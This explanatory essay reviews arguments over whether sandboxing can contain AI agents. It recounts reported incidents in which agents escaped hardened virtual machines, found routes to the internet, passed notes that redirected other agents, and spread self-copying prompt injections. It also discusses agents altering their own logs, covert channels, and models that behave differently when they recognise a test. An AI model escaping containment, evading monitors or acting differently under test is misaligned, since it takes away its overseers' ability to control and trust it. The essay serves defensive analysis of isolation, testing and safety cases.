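In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) sets out to assess other people's arguments. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who normally avoids working on AI. The essay reviews the incidents at OpenAI, mentions similar ones at Anthropic and Google, and notes that outside investigators are still finding traces of agents on public websites.

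Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares the messages between OpenAI's agents to a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Such a worm needs text that hijacks the agent reading it and an agent that will pass the text on. Although OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, the notes they left in shared storage changed what the recipients did. Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could carry such messages between people's personal agents.

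A stronger sandbox around each agent wouldn't stop such a worm, because the text would travel through channels the agents are allowed to use. A laboratory can remove a shared channel its agents don't need, as OpenAI did with the package server. The makers of a personal assistant can't remove email, so Green's comparison is a bigger problem for them. Green adds that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild, although OpenAI researchers have released evidence that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections.

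Some people see the known failures as ordinary security lapses that better engineering would prevent, and plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many agents the same login and let testing continue after an alert. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July, it failed to patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every workload that used tools. Anthropic's four break-ins followed a configuration error by a partner.

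OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among security problems that have "persisted for decades". Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and distracts from the real issues. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

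Better engineering would not have removed every weakness. The server's maker did not know about some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, so no patch existed for them. OpenAI disclosed that in October, after it had strengthened its training environment, its models still escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks. Supporters of the engineering view can answer that finding such holes in a deliberate test is part of good engineering.

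CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, says these failures should be treated as more than operational problems because agents tend to probe their containers. It also warns that a sandbox limits what an agent can reach but not what it may do there. In one of its examples, a gym-booking agent had permission to call the booking service, but nothing restricted whose reservation it could act on, so a working sandbox could still have let it act on the wrong person's.

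Others think that AI systems will become capable enough to break through any fixed barrier. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a finding by the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. The virtual machine gave the agent too much software to attack, and even a harmless feature such as a display added more.

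A stripped-down virtual machine such as Firecracker gives an agent much less to attack, though OpenAI's October results show that hardening alone isn't enough. OpenAI expects models to do most security work, so that defences improve along with the models they have to contain. The defender also has advantages, including the source code, time to test before a run begins and the power to remove a weak component.

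The best model available to test an isolation measure may be weaker than the model that the next training run produces. The defender also has to fix every serious vulnerability, because the agent needs only one to escape.

The engineering view better explains most of the known failures, because nearly all of them involved something a careful operator could have removed or corrected beforehand. Capability explains why such mistakes now matter so much, since a weaker model would have left the shared login and the flawed server alone or failed to exploit them. Repeated tests of a design that engineers have already simplified and repaired could help settle the rest of the dispute. The capability view would gain support if each stronger model found new weaknesses, and the engineering view would gain support if stronger models stopped finding them.

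### What can support a claim of isolation

If an operator claims that an agent's code can't reach the internet, a configuration review checks the settings that should prevent it, such as whether the virtual machine has a network card and which services it can call. The review can find a shared login before any agent uses it, but it won't find an unknown flaw or a setting that has no effect, like the one in InsiderLLM's tests that appeared to block traffic but let it through.

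Testing can catch both if the testers try the right path. Independent testers have less reason to overlook a problem and may think of paths the designers missed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings and worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. These reviews came after the failure, so they could only help explain it.

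Logs show what happened in real use, but only where somebody recorded it. Virtualization Review reports that OpenAI is expanding its security logging and adding classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. Logs also need protection from the agent, which might otherwise alter the record of its own actions. Even a complete log may not reveal a leak through a covert channel, because none of the logged activity has to look like communication.

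A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an organised defence of the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them.

The claim that the agent can't reach the internet would rest on three smaller claims: the virtual machine has no network card, every service the agent can call is itself cut off, and the agent can't escape from the machine. The operator would give evidence for each claim and state its assumptions. The weakest would probably be that the agent can't escape, because it depends on what the agent can do. Writing out the argument makes such a dependence easier to see and lets a reviewer check whether one failure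 would defeat several claims at once.

In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the company's guidelines would require a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case to look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk independently in a dissent report. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run.

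The guidelines also require OpenAI to pause training if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, or if a newly discovered flaw invalidates the case. Internal auditors must have enough access to check the evidence. The dissent report should make it harder for a team to approve its own assumptions. But the report's author, the auditors and the leaders with a veto all belong to a company that loses time and money when a run stops, so these checks are not fully independent either.

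### Why a clean test proves little about a stronger model

Isolation that passes every test can still have a substantial failure rate. If each run has a probability *p* of breaking the isolation, the probability that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would be expected to cause 100 failures.

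This limit also applies only to the same model, in the same environment, on similar tasks. A stronger model may find a flaw that the tested model could not have found in any number of runs. If a breakout requires five difficult steps and the tested model can manage only four, every test will end in failure to escape, but a successor that can manage all five could break out. Testers should record how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded, because a near miss is useful evidence.

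Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI was using smaller training runs and evaluations to validate its safeguards before starting its largest planned run. This order is sensible because a failure in a small run probably does less harm. But the large run is meant to produce a more capable model, so OpenAI has to keep testing during training and be ready to stop. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines also call for tracking during training whether a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test.

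Evidence about a system's isolation applies to a stronger model better than evidence about an earlier model's behaviour. A more capable model still can't use a network if the machine has no network hardware, and a physical limit on outgoing data applies whichever model produces the data. A mathematical proof that a small piece of software follows its rules also remains valid, but it covers only what the rules describe. In the early days of secure operating systems, a researcher proved that a kernel satisfied a formal security model, but the kernel still had a covert channel.
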